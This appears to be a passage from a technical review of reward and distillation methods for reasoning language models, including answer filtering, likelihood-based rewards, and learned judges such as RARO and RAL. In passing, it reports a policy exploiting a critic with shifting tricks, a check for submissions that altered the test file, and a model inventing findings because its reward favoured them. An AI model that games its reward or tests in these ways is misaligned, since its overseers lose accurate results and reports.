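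### How much the correctness filter contributes

Researchers use the checker both to reward the teacher and to filter its solutions, and they can remove the filter without retraining the teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did this in *OpenThoughts*, as part of more than 1,000 experiments on building a reasoning dataset. In most experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 solutions and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. To test filters, they generated twice as many solutions and compared ways of discarding half.

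In mathematics, students trained on a random half scored 64.8% on the benchmarks, while those trained on solutions that a GPT model had judged correct scored 61.4%. No filter in any subject clearly beat training on everything, so the final dataset of 1.2 million solutions has no answer filter. However, the mathematics result is weak evidence about filtering by ground truth, because a GPT model's judgment is less reliable than a comparison with a known answer.

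*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) describes a more direct test with real test suites. The researchers trained one model on 151,000 programs that passed their tests and another on the same number that failed, and the model trained on failed programs did better. Failed programs probably come more often from hard problems, and a long attempt at a hard problem may teach more than a flawless answer to an easy one, so the result does not show that wrong code is better teaching material. A fair test would compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems.

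The choice of teacher matters even when all the answers are correct. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares three teachers using 1.89 million verified solutions, and the models trained on AM-Thinking-v1's solutions performed consistently well. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on several benchmarks. Ground truth therefore seems to matter more for training the teacher than for filtering its solutions.

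The OpenThoughts dataset still depended on ground truth after the filter was dropped, because Guha and colleagues chose the question sources, the teacher and most other parts of the recipe by scores on benchmarks with known answers. The final model also did well on four tests they had kept out of this selection. On one of them, AIME 2025, it solved 53% of the problems, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

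Filtering was still common in 2026. *MMFineReason* (2026) presents 1.8 million solutions to problems with images. The researchers discarded every solution whose answer did not match the known one. They also used known answers to measure difficulty, and selected 123,000 examples that a moderate-sized model never solved.

Using ground-truth answers to prompt the teacher can make the training data worse. When a teacher cannot solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on such solutions sharply lowers accuracy, even when the teacher, problems and filter stay the same. The filter does not remove these solutions because they all end in the right answer. The harm came mostly from telling the teacher to reach the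 answer, not from showing it the answer.

### Rewards from the likelihood of a reference answer

Many collections of questions come with reference answers but no program that can recognise a correct answer in different words. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proposes a method called VeriFree, which takes the reward from the model in training. The model writes its reasoning z for question x. The program then appends the reference answer y* and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. If the only correct answer is the exact text y*, this probability equals the average reward that a checker would give:

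average of [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose that after a piece of reasoning, the model would write the right answer 30% of the time. A checker gives a reward of 1 on three tries out of ten and 0 on the others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's rewards are less noisy.

Longer references cause a problem because multiplying the probabilities of many words gives a tiny number. If each of 20 words has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.12. If one word is an unexpected synonym with probability 0.01, the product drops to 0.001. *RLPR* (2025) describes averaging the probabilities instead, which gives 0.90 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. The method also subtracts the score that the reference would get without the reasoning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*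 (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), the model writes its own answer, and the reward depends on how likely the model would be to produce the reference after that answer. An answer that agrees with the reference should make the reference more likely.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared two simple likelihood rewards with a checker. On DeepMath, a set of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 44.2% before training, 49.3% after training on the better likelihood reward, and 66.2% after training with a checker. On Countdown, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, a smaller model stayed at about 2% with the likelihood reward but reached 57.7% with the checker.

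Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were uninformative. Countdown also violates VeriFree's assumption that only one text is correct. From 19, 11, 48 and 6, both 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and 48/(19 − 11 − 6) make 24, but a likelihood reward is higher for whichever one is the reference. More refined versions of these two baselines might have done better.

### Rewards from telling answers apart

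Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, applies adversarial imitation to language models. One model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic compares that answer with the reference answer and must identify the reference or declare a tie. In the mathematics and Countdown runs, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer as the reference and 0.6 for a tie.

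A critic that is less than 55% sure therefore does best to declare a tie. Once the policy's answers are as good as the references, the policy receives a steady reward of 0.6 instead of one that depends on the critic's guess. Half of the critic's training pairs come from earlier rounds because, without them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer recognised.

RAL, the method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate judge, which can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives a question and one answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference answer. This probability is the policy's reward. RAL mostly pauses the judge's training when the judge becomes too accurate, so that the policy can catch up.

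The table compares both methods with cloning the reference answers and with training on a checker. The Countdown-Code row gives the average reward, which includes 0.2 for each readable but wrong submission. The other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Source of the references | Cloning | Learned reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO: Countdown | GPT-5, without the puzzles it failed | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
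| RARO: DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | Known answers | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RAL: multiplying four-digit numbers | Exact products | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| RAL: Countdown-Code | GPT-5.5, only solutions that passed a checker | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| RAL: chemical formulas | Known formulas | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

RAL matched the checker on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge helped on the third task because it can still score some answers higher than others when all eight attempts at a question are wrong. On chemical formulas, however, cloning did better than either kind of reward, so reinforcement learning was unnecessary there.

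The judges were also powerful. On Countdown-Code, the policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the best judge had 32 billion. With a judge the same size as the policy, the average reward was only 0.72. The judge's instructions included the rules of the puzzle and whether the submission had altered the test file. A capable model with those instructions might recognise many wrong answers without reference answers. RAL also trained for longer than the runs with a checker. Both teams used scores on questions with known answers to choose which checkpoint to report.

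Every reference in the table was correct, or at least came from a source its users treat as correct. For multiplication, a program that has the right product can check an answer by comparing two numbers, so RAL removes the comparison but still depends on the ground truth. These experiments usefully test whether a judge can learn what correctness means, but they do not show how well the methods work when references contain mistakes, as they normally would in a field without a checker.

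Some related methods need more supervision. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that requires an expert's full reasoning. Bou and colleagues mention another that multiplies the judge's score by a checker's verdict, and a third that trains a student to imitate a stronger model's answers.

### Supervision moved or supervision reused

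On one reading, distillation only moves the supervision to an earlier stage. DeepSeek's small models could learn without a reward because DeepSeek had already collected problems with known answers, built test suites and trained a large model on them. The Countdown solutions likewise came from GPT-5, which someone else had trained, and the researchers discarded the puzzles it could not solve. A developer who has a new task and no way to check answers to it does not have a teacher model like these.

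The opposing view is that the supervision is needed only once. DeepSeek used one collection of solutions to train six models that would otherwise each have needed their own run of reinforcement learning. Guha and colleagues did no reinforcement learning of their own, yet trained what was then the best 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on open data. The saving is larger than in Ho and Ermon's experiments because a distilled model is much smaller than its teacher and takes much less compute to run.

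Both readings fit the evidence from mathematics and programming, but they have different implications for other tasks. A missing checker is less of an obstacle if people can write equally useful solutions, or if reasoning learned on checked problems carries over to those tasks.

The evidence on human-written solutions is discouraging so far. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a small Gemma model reached 17% accuracy after training on correct human solutions, 19% after training on a larger Gemma model's incorrect solutions, and 23% after training on that model's correct ones. Accuracy rose to 20% when the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, so part of the human data's disadvantage seems to be unfamiliar wording. The larger Gemma model predates reasoning models such as R1, so the advantage of its solutions is not clear evidence for the value of a checker.

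*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the role of the teacher's training. A few solutions from a reasoning model were enough to make a student reason at length and correct itself. Solutions from ordinary language models did not have this effect, and neither did human solutions that the researchers had refined over several rounds. This supports the first reading, since the useful solutions came from the kind of model that developers train on checked answers. But the datasets were tiny, and people who write out a solution usually leave out their false starts. Recording how experts think through a problem might work better.

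Skill on checked problems also doesn't guarantee good answers to open-ended requests. R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, scored 53.6 on ArenaHard and 24.7 on AlpacaEval, compared with 85.5 and 70.0 for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. V3 was also trained on general conversation, so the comparison mostly shows that R1-Zero's rewards could not replace that training.

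Learned rewards have had some success in fields without a checker. Cai and colleagues trained a model on about 40,000 poems, presumably almost all by human poets, paired with prompts written by GPT-5. GPT-5 rated the model's poems above the originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained to imitate the poems. The starting model was not a reasoning model, so the result depends less on earlier training on checked answers. But GPT-5 was also used to choose the checkpoint, and no people judged the poems.

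Bou and colleagues used human judges to evaluate a model they had trained to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles. The training references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical researchers saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models used as judges made the same mistake less often, 35% of the time.

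An abstract can look real without describing good research. The model received only a title, so any preliminary findings it mentioned were invented, and the reward encouraged this because real abstracts report such findings. The starting model also came from the Qwen3 family, whose developers had already used reinforcement learning and distillation. A clearer test would take two versions of one model, only one of which had already learned from checked answers, train both on the same human-written references, and ask experts to judge the quality of the work. If both improved equally, most of the improvement would come from the human references, but if only the version trained on checked answers improved, the method would still depend on a checker from another field.
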